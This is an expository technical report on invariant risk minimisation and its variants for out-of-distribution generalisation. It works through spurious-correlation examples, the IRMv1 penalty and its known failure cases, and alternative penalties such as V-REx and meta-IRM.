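# Invariant risk minimisation and its game-theoretic variant

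## Training environments, spurious correlations and the idea of invariance

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method of training a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it also performs well on data from new ones. It keeps the features whose relation to the label is the same in every training source and discards the rest, in the hope that the remaining features are causes of the label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, building on earlier statistical work on finding causes from data. A later variant turns the training into a game in which each source has its own classifier and the model predicts with the average of the classifiers' outputs. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to reduce the model's ordinary loss on that classifier's source.

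The usual example is a network trained to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most cows are in green pasture and most camels are in desert. The network can fail on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach, because it has learned, roughly, to label green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels.

Ordinary training makes this outcome likely. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the model with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data, and this objective doesn't distinguish the shape of the animal from the colour of the ground. If nine in ten cow pictures contain grass, then grass is good evidence for "cow" on the training set, and a model that ignores it usually has a higher training loss. Background is also easy to detect. Large networks can fit their training data in many ways, and Arjovsky and colleagues argue that training tends to settle on the simplest fit,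 which is more likely to rely on a big green texture than on the outline of an animal.

The beach cow example comes from a real failure. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image tagger. For a cow in an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were about water, beach and the absence of people, and none mentioned a cow. They then measured the effect using wildlife cameras fixed at twenty places in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on ten of the places misclassified 19.06% of new images from those places and 41.04% of images from nine others, although the region and the species were the same. Cropping each image to the animal cut these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error still more than doubled at new places. Scenery therefore probably doesn't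 explain the whole increase, since lighting and camera type also differ between places.

Newer models still have this problem. *CounterAnimal* is a dataset of photographs showing 45 kinds of animal against typical and untypical backgrounds. According to *SwordBench* (2026), the dataset's creators found that CLIP models, which learn from captioned images, do markedly worse on the photographs with untypical backgrounds. However, *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on background cannot explain all of that drop.

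### Environments, risk and interventions

An environment is a data source or condition with its own joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. Much of the literature calls this a "domain". *Domain Generalization* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes domain adaptation, in which the learner gets some unlabelled examples from the test domain, from domain generalisation, in which it gets none. IRM addresses domain generalisation.

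The risk of a model f in environment e is its expected loss there:

Rₑ(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with X and Y drawn from environment e.

Training data come from a few environments, but the model has to work in a much larger set, which contains the training environments and every other condition that might arise, including hypothetical ones. The out-of-distribution (OOD) risk of f is the maximum of Rₑ(f) over this larger set, so a model that does badly in even one environment has a high OOD risk.

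Progress is possible because the training environments differ from each other. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on pasture and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass is strong in both, but its strength varies, which suggests that it may change again. Pooling and shuffling the data removes this evidence, yet it is routine practice. For example, the original NIST collection of handwritten characters came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST, the popular set of digit images derived from it, shuffled the writers so that training and test sets would look alike.

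To say which new environments are fair game, Arjovsky and colleagues borrow the structural equation model from the theory of causation. Such a model is a list of assignments, one per variable. Each assignment computes a variable from its direct causes, called its parents, and an independent noise term, and no variable may be its own cause through a loop. An intervention replaces one or more of the assignments, and each intervention produces a new environment. An intervention counts as valid under three conditions:

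- the causal graph still has no loops;
- the expected value of Y given its parents stays the same;
- the variance of Y around that expected value stays within a finite range (with unlimited noise in Y, every model would have infinite OOD risk).

Here, a causal feature is a parent of Y, and an anti-causal feature is an effect of Y. A valid intervention may completely change how an effect is assigned, and therefore its relation to Y, but it must leave the expected value of Y given its parents unchanged. A feature is stable if its relation to the label is the same in every environment under consideration, and spurious if the relation changes. A stable feature is not necessarily causal. For example, if both countries happened to photograph 90% of their cows on grass, grass would look stable.

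Researchers disagree about which everyday learning problems are anti-causal. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute to Bernhard Schölkopf the view that an image of a handwritten digit is an effect of the digit the writer had in mind. They also present the opposite view, that the label in a dataset is usually a human annotator's response to the pixels, so the pixels cause the label and the relation between them should be fairly stable. This stability would help explain why ERM works so well on ordinary benchmarks. The explanation would not apply if the input were an X-ray and the label a biopsy result, because nobody derived that label from the image.

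### A three-variable example

Arjovsky and colleagues reduce the cow problem to three assignments:

- X₁ ← Gaussian noise with variance σ²
- Y ← X₁ + Gaussian noise with variance σ²
- X₂ ← Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1

X₁, which represents the animal's shape, causes Y, and Y causes X₂, which represents the background. There are two training environments, with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, and the task is to predict Y by linear regression.

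| Regression of Y on | Coefficients, σ² = 10 | Coefficients, σ² = 20 | Mean squared error, σ² = 10 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ alone | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on X₁ has the same coefficient in both environments. It is also by far the worst predictor on the training data. X₂ is a copy of Y with a little noise added, so a learner that only minimises training error would use it.

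In a new environment, a valid intervention could set X₂ to a million, or any other value, regardless of Y. Every rule with a non-zero coefficient on X₂ therefore has infinite OOD risk. The rule "predict X₁" has an error equal to the variance of the noise in Y, which is finite by assumption. Stability alone does not single out this rule, because always predicting zero is also stable. However, that rule's error grows without limit as interventions push X₁ further from zero.

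A little algebra shows why several standard methods miss the stable rule. Consider the rule that predicts X₁ + b(X₂ − X₁), so that b is the weight on X₂ and 1 − b the weight on X₁. Its mean squared error is

(1 − b)²σ² + b²,

which is smallest at b = σ²/(σ² + 1).

Pooling the two environments in equal parts is equivalent to using their average variance, 15, so ERM gives X₂ a weight of 15/16, or about 0.94. In a new environment where σ² is only 0.1, this pooled rule has an error of about 0.88, compared with 0.1 for the rule based on X₁.

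Worst-case training, also called robust learning, minimises the largest training loss instead of the average. Its objective resembles OOD risk, which is also a maximum, but the resulting predictor relies on the spurious feature slightly more than ERM's does. The error formula grows with σ², so the training environment with σ² = 20 always has the largest loss, and the method returns that environment's own regression, with a weight of 0.95 on X₂. Some versions first subtract a baseline from each loss so that noisy environments do not dominate. With the variance of Y as the baseline, the method returns the other environment's regression, with a weight of 0.91 on X₂.

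Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution of worst-case training is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training losses. In this example, minimising any such average gives X₂ a coefficient between 0.91 and 0.95. Reweighting the training environments protects against new mixtures of them, but the stable rule is not the best rule for any mixture.

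Distribution matching, a technique from domain adaptation, trains a representation (the part of the model that turns an input into features) until the features have the same distribution in every environment. Here it rules out X₁, the feature the learner needs, because the variance of X₁ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The only linear combination of X₁ and X₂ with the same variance in both environments is zero. Matching can also fail in classification, even when training on the source alone would work. Suppose half the source examples are positive, nine tenths of the target examples are positive, and nothing else differs. A classifier that predicts well on the source and has matched features must also call half the target examples positive, so it can be right on at most 60% of them (Arjovsky and colleagues give 20%, which does not follow from their set-up).

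By giving up X₂, however, the stable rule accepts training errors of 10 and 20 when errors below 1 were possible. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same trade-off with pictures of cows and camels. Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of pictures in one training environment and in 70% in another. A model that ignores the background is the best choice for a new environment where the match never holds, but it can lose accuracy where the match holds more than half the time. Judging models by their worst-case risk over all valid environments favours ignoring the background, though someone who expects mild shifts could reasonably choose to use it.

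### Invariant causal prediction

The idea of using several environments to find a stable rule predates IRM. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a known property of causal models: if one intervenes on any variables other than Y, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes does not change. Their method, invariant causal prediction, runs this backwards. It assumes that for some set of variables, a linear model of Y has the same coefficients and the same noise distribution in every environment, with noise independent of the variables in the set. Then it proceeds as follows:

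1. For each subset of the variables, test whether a regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and the same residual distribution in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Report the variables that appear in every subset that passed.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then the true set of causes passes with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it passes, the intersection of all passing sets contains only true causes. So with probability at least 1 − α the method's output includes no false cause, even if nobody knows which variables the interventions acted on. With a single environment the empty set passes, so the intersection is empty and the method identifies no causes. Further conditions are needed to guarantee that it finds every cause. For linear models with Gaussian noise, one sufficient condition that Peters and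 colleagues prove is a separate intervention on each variable other than Y.

They tested the method on yeast, using activity levels for 6,170 genes. One environment was unmodified yeast, and the other was strains with a single gene deleted. The method produced eight cause-and-effect pairs that could be checked against held-out deletions. Six were right, whereas random guessing would be expected to get 9.2% right. No competing method got more than two of its top eight right. Eight pairs is a small sample, but the result is evidence that invariance can identify causes when the variables are meaningful quantities that have already been measured.

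The method still fails on the three-variable example. X₁ has the right coefficient in both environments, but its residuals have variance 10 in one and 20 in the other, so the test rejects it. The test also rejects the other three subsets (the empty set, X₂ alone, and both together), so the method identifies no cause. IRM requires only that the best prediction from the chosen features be the same in every environment, so the noise can differ.

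The search also takes a lot of computation, since even thirteen variables have 8,192 subsets. For the yeast data, Peters and colleagues first screened the candidates down to ten per gene and then tried sets of at most three. Gu and colleagues later proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in two environments, even for linear models with exactly known covariances. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. This is a worst-case result about choosing among given variables, and they also offer an estimator that is efficient under extra assumptions. They add that invariant causal prediction easily ends up with the empty set when there are too few interventions, even with unlimited data.

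Peters and colleagues worked out their method mainly for linear models and only sketched a nonlinear version. A more basic problem with images is that the method chooses among given variables, and pixels are not suitable ones. A pixel is not a cause of "cow" in any useful sense, and no subset of pixels amounts to the animal's shape. A method for images has to construct the stable feature as well as recognise it, so IRM tries to learn a representation on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment.

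### Coloured MNIST

To test this on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built Coloured MNIST, a two-class version of the MNIST handwritten digits in which they controlled the spurious feature, colour, exactly. Digits 0 to 4 get the preliminary label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get the label 1. They then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so even a classifier that recognises every digit can predict the final label from the digit alone only 75% of the time. Each image is red or green, and the colour agrees with the final label in 80% of cases in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment.

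The flipped labels make the task hard. If no labels were flipped, shape would predict the label perfectly and ERM would gain little from using colour. Because some are flipped, colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments. Colour is also more likely to be right when the two features disagree, so even the most accurate rule that can use both features predicts from colour alone. That rule is 80% and 90% accurate in the training environments but 10% accurate in the test environment, while a rule that uses only shape is 75% accurate in all three. The only sign in training that colour is unreliable is the ten-point difference in its accuracy between the two environments.

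The causal order is the same as in the three-variable example, in that the digit influences the label and the label influences the colour. The dataset is easier in one respect, because the mix of digits and the share of each label are identical in all three environments. As Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge, a method that matches the distribution of features within each label class could therefore in principle solve it equally well. This would no longer hold if the mix of digits changed between environments.

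## What an invariant predictor is, and the penalty used to find one

IRM splits a model into a representation Φ and a classifier w, which turns the features from Φ into a prediction. The whole model is written w∘Φ. (The literature calls w a classifier even when the task is regression.) Arjovsky and colleagues say that a representation elicits an invariant predictor across a set of environments if one classifier on top of it is optimal in all of them at once. In symbols, for every environment e in the set,

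w ∈ argmin Rₑ(w̄∘Φ), where the minimum is over all classifiers w̄.

In the cow photographs, if Φ passes on only the animal's shape, the best classifier for labelling that shape "cow" or "camel" is the same in both countries. If Φ also passes on the grass, the best classifier relies on grass more in the country where 90% of cows stand on it than in the country where 80% do, so no single classifier is optimal in both.

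With squared error, or with cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification), the best prediction for a feature value depends only on the average label among the inputs that have this value. The definition is then equivalent to requiring that E[Y | Φ(X) = h] be the same in any two environments for every feature value h that occurs in both. A representation that encodes which country each photograph came from would satisfy this condition whatever else it encodes, because the two environments would share no feature values.

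Arjovsky and colleagues compare invariance to a physical law. With the right variables, the same equations describe a falling apple and an orbiting planet, which otherwise look unrelated. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) extends the comparison by treating IRM as an instance of the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of science, where the environments are the transformations and the classifier is what stays the same under them.

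### Why the risk term is needed

A representation can satisfy the definition and still be useless. If Φ maps every input to zero, a classifier on top of it can output only one number, and under squared error the best number is the average label. If the average label is the same in every environment, the same classifier is optimal in all of them. This is why always predicting zero counted as stable in the three-variable example, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂.

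Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, propose a score for how invariant a representation is, and it has the same problem. ERM always scores 1 and an ideally invariant representation scores 0, but a representation that maps everything to zero also scores 0. They conclude that one has to weigh the score against predictive performance.

IRM therefore looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total training risk:

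minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to w ∈ argmin Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) for every training environment e.

In the three-variable example, always predicting zero gives errors of 20 and 40 in the two training environments, while using X₁ as the prediction gives errors of 10 and 20, so the objective favours X₁.

*Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, solving this problem also minimises the OOD risk. But the problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains its own minimisation, so every change to Φ would mean finding the best classifier in each environment again. In practice, people train IRMv1, which uses a penalty instead, and much of the later criticism is about what is lost by replacing the constraints.

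### From the constraint to IRMv1

The first step is to turn the hard constraints into a penalised loss,

Σₑ [Rₑ(w∘Φ) + λ·D(w, Φ, e)],

where D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and λ sets the balance between training risk and invariance. D should be differentiable, so that gradient descent can reduce it.

Suppose w is linear and the loss is squared error. The best classifier in environment e then has a closed form, wₑ = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹E[ΦY], and an obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and wₑ. This choice fails on the three-variable example. Let the representation be (X₁, cX₂), so that c controls how much of the spurious feature gets through, and let w = (1, 0). Write s for the variance σ² that changes between environments. For any c other than zero, the squared distance works out as

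(s/(s + 1))²·(1 + 1/c²).

The distance is zero at c = 0, the desired value, but enormous when c is close to 0, because the best classifier compensates for a very faint X₂ by giving it a very large weight. The penalty also falls as c grows, so gradient descent would push the representation to include more of the spurious feature. Arjovsky and colleagues write that the penalty approaches zero for large c, but by the formula it levels off, at 0.83 for s = 10. They report that heavy regularisation of the regression does not fix these problems.

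Both problems come from the matrix inverse, and one can avoid it. The best classifier satisfies the normal equations, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], so D can instead measure how badly w violates them:

D(w, Φ, e) = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖².

In the same example this equals c²s², a smooth parabola with its minimum at c = 0.

The optimiser could still drive this penalty to zero without learning anything, because shrinking the representation by a factor γ and enlarging the classifier by 1/γ leaves the predictions unchanged but shrinks the penalty by γ². Fixing the classifier prevents this. For any invertible map Ψ, the model w∘Φ equals (w∘Ψ⁻¹)∘(Ψ∘Φ), so one can choose any non-zero linear classifier in advance and let the representation adapt. One permitted choice is (1, 0, …, 0), which uses only the first feature. Theorem 4 of the IRM paper explains why a single feature is enough, at least for linear models.

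The theorem takes risks Rₑ that are convex and differentiable, and a linear predictor with coefficients v. There exist a matrix Φ and weights w such that v = Φᵀw and w is optimal on top of Φ in every environment if and only if

vᵀ∇Rₑ(v) = 0 for every environment e.

The matrices that work are those whose null space is orthogonal to v and contains every gradient ∇Rₑ(v).

The proof starts from an optimal w. The derivative of the risk with respect to w, Φ∇Rₑ(v), is then zero, and multiplying it by wᵀ gives the condition. Conversely, if the gradients are all orthogonal to v, they lie in a subspace orthogonal to v, and any Φ with that subspace as its null space works. The simplest such Φ has v as its only row and the number 1 as its classifier.

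The quantity vᵀ∇Rₑ(v) is the slope of the risk in environment e as one rescales the predictor v. So a linear predictor is invariant when rescaling it would not lower the risk in any environment. This gives one equation per environment, vᵀ∇Rₑ(v) = 0. With squared error, the coefficient vectors that satisfy each equation form an ellipsoid through zero, and the invariant predictors lie where the ellipsoids meet. This set can have several separate pieces, so the solution gradient descent finds depends on where it starts.

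The last step extends the penalty to other losses. With squared error and a classifier fixed at 1.0, the normal-equation penalty is a quarter of the squared derivative of the risk with respect to w. That derivative exists for any differentiable loss, which gives IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ·‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1.0‖²] over Φ.

Φ is now the whole network, including its output. The number w is fixed at 1.0 and is included only so that the derivative with respect to it can be taken. If the network has several outputs, w multiplies all of them. With λ = 0 the method is ERM, and as λ grows it approaches the hard constraint that every derivative be zero.

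In practice one estimates the derivative from small random batches of data. Squaring a single estimate would add its variance to the penalty, so Arjovsky and colleagues multiply estimates from two separate batches from the same environment, which gives an unbiased estimate of the squared derivative.

### The penalty on the three-variable example

How well the penalty works on the example it was designed for is a matter of algebra (the report's own calculation). Take the predictor aX₁ + bX₂. Half the derivative with respect to w, at w = 1, is E[f² − fY] with f = aX₁ + bX₂. The example's variances and covariances are E[X₁²] = E[X₁X₂] = E[X₁Y] = s, E[X₂Y] = 2s and E[X₂²] = 2s + 1. The penalty therefore vanishes when

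s(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

With one environment, the solutions of this equation form an ellipse in the plane of a and b, which includes that environment's own least-squares rule, with its spurious weight. If the equation has to hold for two different values of s, the bracket and b² must each be zero, so b = 0 and a² = a. The only solutions left are the causal rule (1, 0) and the useless rule (0, 0), and minimising the risk term selects the causal rule.

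This result holds exactly only in the limit of large λ. The two ellipses touch at (1, 0) without crossing, so a small weight on X₂ can add very little penalty. Along the path away from (1, 0) where the penalty grows most slowly, it grows only as the fourth power of b. With training variances of 10 and 20, setting λ to 100 still leaves a weight of about 0.46 on X₂, compared with 0.94 under ERM. Bringing the weight down to 0.1 takes a λ of about 16,000. The sample code from Arjovsky and colleagues for a version of this example multiplies the training error by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unchanged, which is equivalent to a λ of 100,000. Even a weight of 0.1 leaves the OOD risk infinite, though it would help a great deal against milder shifts.

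### A zero penalty without invariance

Arjovsky and colleagues knew that fixing a linear classifier might admit some non-invariant predictors. They expected the risk term to rule out the obvious ones, but left open whether there were others that neither the risk term nor the penalty would rule out. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found some in almost the smallest possible example, in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*.

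A simplified version of Coloured MNIST replaces each image with two bits, X₁ and X₂. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁, which represents the digit's shape, equals Y except that it flips with probability α. X₂, which represents the colour, equals Y except that it flips with probability β. Only β changes between environments. The loss is half the squared error.

IRM works in the original Coloured MNIST setting, where α = 0.25 and the training values of β are 0.1 and 0.2. ERM predicts from the colour, and its loss in a test environment with β = 0.9 is 0.985, about twice the 0.5 from always predicting zero. Solving the full IRM problem gives the rule 0.5·X₁, which has a loss of 0.375 in every environment. Scalar IRM, the limit of IRMv1 as λ grows, finds the same rule.

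Then they made shape the more reliable feature, with α = 0.1 and β set to 0.2 and 0.25 in training. This might seem easier.

| Predictor | Output when X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1 | Output when X₁ = 1, X₂ = −1 | Loss, β = 0.2 | Loss, β = 0.25 | Loss, β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
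| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(Flipping both inputs flips the sign of the output. Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM's test loss, but the predictions they list give 0.30.)

Scalar IRM depends on colour more than ERM does and performs worse in the test environment. As λ rises from zero, IRMv1 moves smoothly from the ERM rule to the scalar IRM rule, so a stronger penalty makes the model less invariant.

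Léon Bottou, one of the authors of IRM, worked out exactly when this happens and sent the calculation to Kamath and colleagues. Write the predictor as aX₁ + bX₂, and let r = 1 − 2α and q = 1 − 2β be the correlations of shape and colour with the label. The penalty vanishes when

a² + b² + 2abrq = ar + bq.

Subtracting the equations for two values of q leaves 2abr = b. Either b = 0, which gives the zero rule and the rule based on shape, or a = 1/(2r) and b² = 1/2 − 1/(4r²). The second pair of solutions uses colour and exists only when r² is greater than 1/2, that is, when α is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. The first successful demonstration of IRMv1, on the original Coloured MNIST, happened to use α = 0.25, where these false solutions do not exist.

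The false solution passes because the penalty depends on only one number per environment. When shape and colour disagree, scalar IRM outputs 0.29, but the correct averages are 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other. When they agree, it outputs 0.96, but the correct averages are 0.95 and 0.93. The output is therefore too low in the first case and too high in the second, and in each environment the two errors cancel exactly if the only change allowed is rescaling the output. A classifier that could adjust each output value separately would have a different optimum in each environment, which the definition of invariance rules out.

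Adding more environments of the same kind doesn't help, because Kamath and colleagues prove that any two distinct values of β already determine the full set of predictors with zero penalty. Scalar IRM then picks the one with the lowest training loss, which is the false predictor unless the average β in training is between about 0.29 and 0.71. Something similar happens with logistic loss when α is below 0.077.

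They also trained neural networks on Coloured MNIST images, repeating each setting 100 times with random hyperparameters. In the original setting with squared error, IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on test loss. In the setting where the theory predicts failure, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM rather than worse, probably because real training does not reach the exact optimum that the theory describes. In the original setting, choosing the run with the lowest training objective gave a model that did notably worse on the test environment than always predicting zero. Arjovsky and colleagues had avoided this problem by choosing hyperparameters according to accuracy in all three environments, including the test one.

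### When an invariant predictor generalises badly

The failure above occurs with the penalty but not with the full IRM problem. Kamath and colleagues also built a case in which the full problem gives the wrong answer.

Two features, X₁ and X₂, each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is 0.3·X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3·X₂ given X₂ alone. Each feature is stable on its own, but their joint relation to the label changes, so no invariant predictor can use both. IRM selects the one with the lower training loss. The rule based on X₁ has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the rule based on X₂ has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between −1/6 and 1/3 and controls how often X₂ equals zero.

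If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects X₂. As θ approaches 1/3 in a new environment, X₂ keeps the same relation to the label but is almost always zero. It therefore carries almost no information, and the resulting predictor does no better than predicting zero.

A stricter definition would exclude X₂ here by requiring the joint distribution of the features and the label to be the same in every environment, which would also make the loss the same. But it would rule out every representation whenever the share of cows differs between two countries, so Kamath and colleagues consider it too strict. They conclude that the right definition of invariance depends on what one knows about the possible environments.

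This all assumes exact knowledge of each environment's distribution. With finite samples, even a stable feature has a slightly different relation to the label in each dataset, so probably no useful predictor satisfies the constraints exactly. To imitate sampling noise, Kamath and colleagues took three two-bit environments with α = 0.25, in which scalar IRM succeeds, and changed the flip probabilities by at most 0.005. Scalar IRM then returned the zero rule. IRMv1's solution hardly changed at moderate λ, but above some value of λ it also dropped abruptly to zero.

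This makes λ hard to set. The three-variable example needs a very large λ to get rid of the spurious feature, but too large a λ gives worse results when the data are noisy. In principle λ should grow with the amount of data, though Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it. They suggest accepting any classifier whose risk is within some small ε of the best in each environment, but they leave open how to do this in practice.

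*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) found a milder form of the same trade-off in an experiment on text, where the spurious feature was an actor's name. Raising λ from 10 to 100 cut a measure of the model's sensitivity to the name from 0.146 to 0.049, but accuracy on shifted data also fell, from 0.745 to 0.704. At the strongest setting, the name's effect on positive examples changed sign instead of disappearing.

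### Other penalties

One response, proposed by Krueger and colleagues in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), was to penalise differences between the training risks instead. Worst-case training protects against mixtures of the training environments with non-negative weights. Risk extrapolation also allows negative weights, so it covers environments that differ from each other in the same direction as the training ones but by more. A simpler version, V-REx, adds a multiple of the variance of the training risks to their sum. As the multiple grows without limit, so does the penalty on any predictor with unequal risks, leaving only predictors whose risks are equal.

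*Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) reports that risk extrapolation's creators found its variance version (V-REx) smoother to optimise, and argue that it copes with changes in the distribution of inputs that can easily make IRM fail. Xie, Ye and colleagues objected in *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) that V-REx had no theory behind it, and proposed a slightly different variance penalty that they say finds an invariant predictor under certain conditions.

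*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) addresses the same problem as Kamath and colleagues, that a non-invariant solution can satisfy IRMv1's constraint with a lower training loss than the invariant one. Its method, MRI-v1, requires the average product of prediction and label to be equal across environments. This constraint is linear in the prediction, so with a linear model and a convex loss the problem has only one optimum.

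None of these penalties selects the right predictor in all the small examples. The table gives the predictor each one selects when its constraint holds exactly (again the report's own calculation, with squared error).

| Penalty | Three-variable example | Two bits, α = 0.25 | Two bits, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | X₁, correct | shape, correct | shape and colour |
| V-REx | X₂ | shape, correct | shape, correct |
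| MRI-v1 | always zero | shape, correct | shape, correct |

V-REx works on the counterexample of Kamath and colleagues but fails on the three-variable example, where it predicts Y from the spurious feature alone. The risk of aX₁ + bX₂ there is s[(a + b − 1)² + (1 − b)²] + b², which is equal at two values of s only if a = 0 and b = 1. The causal rule has unequal risks because the noise in Y differs between environments, and equal risks are the wrong target when some environments are noisier than others. MRI-v1 fails on the same example because the variance of X₁ changes, and with it the average product of X₁ and Y. Neither quantity varies in the two-bit family. The choice of penalty therefore depends partly on an assumption about what stays constant, which the training data may not be able to confirm.

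Another penalty, InvRat, measures violations of the definition directly. Tang and Liu list it and attribute it to Chang and colleagues. It takes the loss of the shared classifier in each environment and subtracts the loss of the best classifier for that environment alone. If the environment's own classifier can adjust each output value separately, the false two-bit solution gets a positive penalty. However, InvRat requires training an extra classifier for every environment, which IRMv1 was meant to avoid.

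### Getting the optimiser to the right solution

Even when the penalty has the right minimum, training may not reach it. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) treats the training risk and the penalty as two competing objectives. The Pareto front is the set of predictors for which lowering either objective means raising the other. Adding the two with a fixed λ, as IRMv1 does, cannot reach solutions on non-convex parts of the front. The invariant predictor may also not be on the front at all. In the two-bit example with α = 0.1, the false solution and the shape rule both have a penalty of zero, but the false solution has the lower training risk, so no value of λ would select the shape rule.

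The IRMv1 penalty can also have little effect early in training. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) analyses a simple model in which the weight on a feature is the product of two trainable parameters, as in a two-layer network. Expanded around zero, the ordinary loss has a second-order term in these parameters, but the penalty starts at fourth order. If the parameters start small, the penalty is therefore negligible at first, and the ordinary loss largely determines which features begin to grow. The same is true of V-REx if a model that outputs zero has equal risk in every environment.

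A third difficulty is that a large enough network can fit every training label exactly. Its loss is then at a minimum in every environment, so rescaling the output can't improve it, and the IRMv1 penalty is zero whichever features the network used. This is consistent with the results in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (Bae, Choi and Lee, 2021), where IRMv1 failed to find an invariant predictor on small training sets although its penalty was close to zero. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) also concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and tends to overfit.

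Two of the proposed fixes are meant to limit this overfitting. Bayesian IRM, by Lin and colleagues, replaces the single best classifier in the penalty with a probability distribution over classifiers given the data. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) explains that a distribution, unlike a point estimate, accounts for uncertainty in the classifier when data are scarce. Sparse IRM, by Zhou and colleagues, instead limits the network by learning a random mask meant to filter out spurious features during training. *RELand* (2023), which applies IRM to predicting where landmines lie, uses a small network from the start to reduce the capacity for overfitting. None of these changes removes the false solutions in the two-bit example, which exist even with unlimited data and a model with only two coefficients.

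Bae and colleagues returned to the two-level problem and dropped the fixed linear classifier. Their method, meta-IRM, borrows from meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new tasks. For each training environment, meta-IRM copies the model and updates the copy by gradient descent on that environment's data. It then measures the updated copy's loss on the other environments, and changes the original model to reduce the sum of these losses. A further term keeps the losses close to each other, much as V-REx does. In their experiments, meta-IRM generalised better than IRMv1 and the other variants they tried, including when data were scarce.

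Bae and colleagues describe meta-IRM as solving the original IRM problem without simplification, which seems too strong. IRM's constraint requires a classifier that is optimal in each environment, but meta-IRM's inner loop takes only one or a few gradient steps towards one. Meta-IRM also has to differentiate through those steps, which requires second derivatives of the loss. They found that a first-order approximation, which needs less computation, performed worse.

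## When invariance across training environments carries over to new ones

IRM can check for invariance only in its training environments, but the OOD risk is a maximum over every environment that might arise. Arjovsky and colleagues first argue that a predictor with low training error will have low error in every environment if it is invariant across all of them. They then need to show that invariance across the training environments implies invariance across all environments. If it does, the predictor is also causal, since by their account a predictor is invariant across all valid interventions exactly when it uses the direct causes of the label and nothing else.

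The first step can fail, as Kamath and colleagues showed with a stable feature that becomes almost constant in a new environment. Most of the later debate is about the second step, which can also fail, as in the three-variable example where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Zero is the best constant prediction of Y in both training environments, but if an intervention sets X₁ to 5, the best constant is 5.

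Invariance across the training environments carries over to new ones only if there are enough training environments to expose every spurious feature. The new environments must also contain only feature values covered by the training data, unless the model is simple enough to extrapolate beyond them. The environments must differ in their spurious features, but the label must depend on its causes in the same way in all of them.

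### How many environments a linear model needs

The main guarantee in the IRM paper, Theorem 9, is for linear regression. It assumes that the data in every environment follow

Y = Z₁·γ + ε, X = S(Z₁, Z₂).

Z₁ contains the stable features, and ε is mean-zero noise independent of Z₁. Z₂ contains the other features, whose correlations with Z₁ and ε may differ between environments. The learner observes only X, a d-dimensional linear mixture of Z₁ and Z₂, and some linear map must recover Z₁ from X. ERM uses Z₂ because Z₂ carries information about ε.

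Let the representation Φ be a d × d matrix of rank r, so it keeps r independent combinations of the inputs. Suppose there are at least d − r + d/r training environments and they are in "linear general position", a condition on how much they differ. Then any classifier optimal on top of Φ in all the training environments is also optimal in every other environment that follows the model.

The proof is short. Let v = Φᵀw be the coefficients that the predictor puts on X, and let v* be the coefficients of the correct rule, which predicts Z₁·γ. The classifier w is optimal in environment e when Φqₑ = 0, where

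qₑ = E[XXᵀ](v − v*) − E[Xε].

Every qₑ must therefore lie in the null space of Φ, which has d − r dimensions. But general position means that if v − v* were non-zero, the vectors qₑ would span more than d − r dimensions and could not all lie in that null space. So v equals v*.

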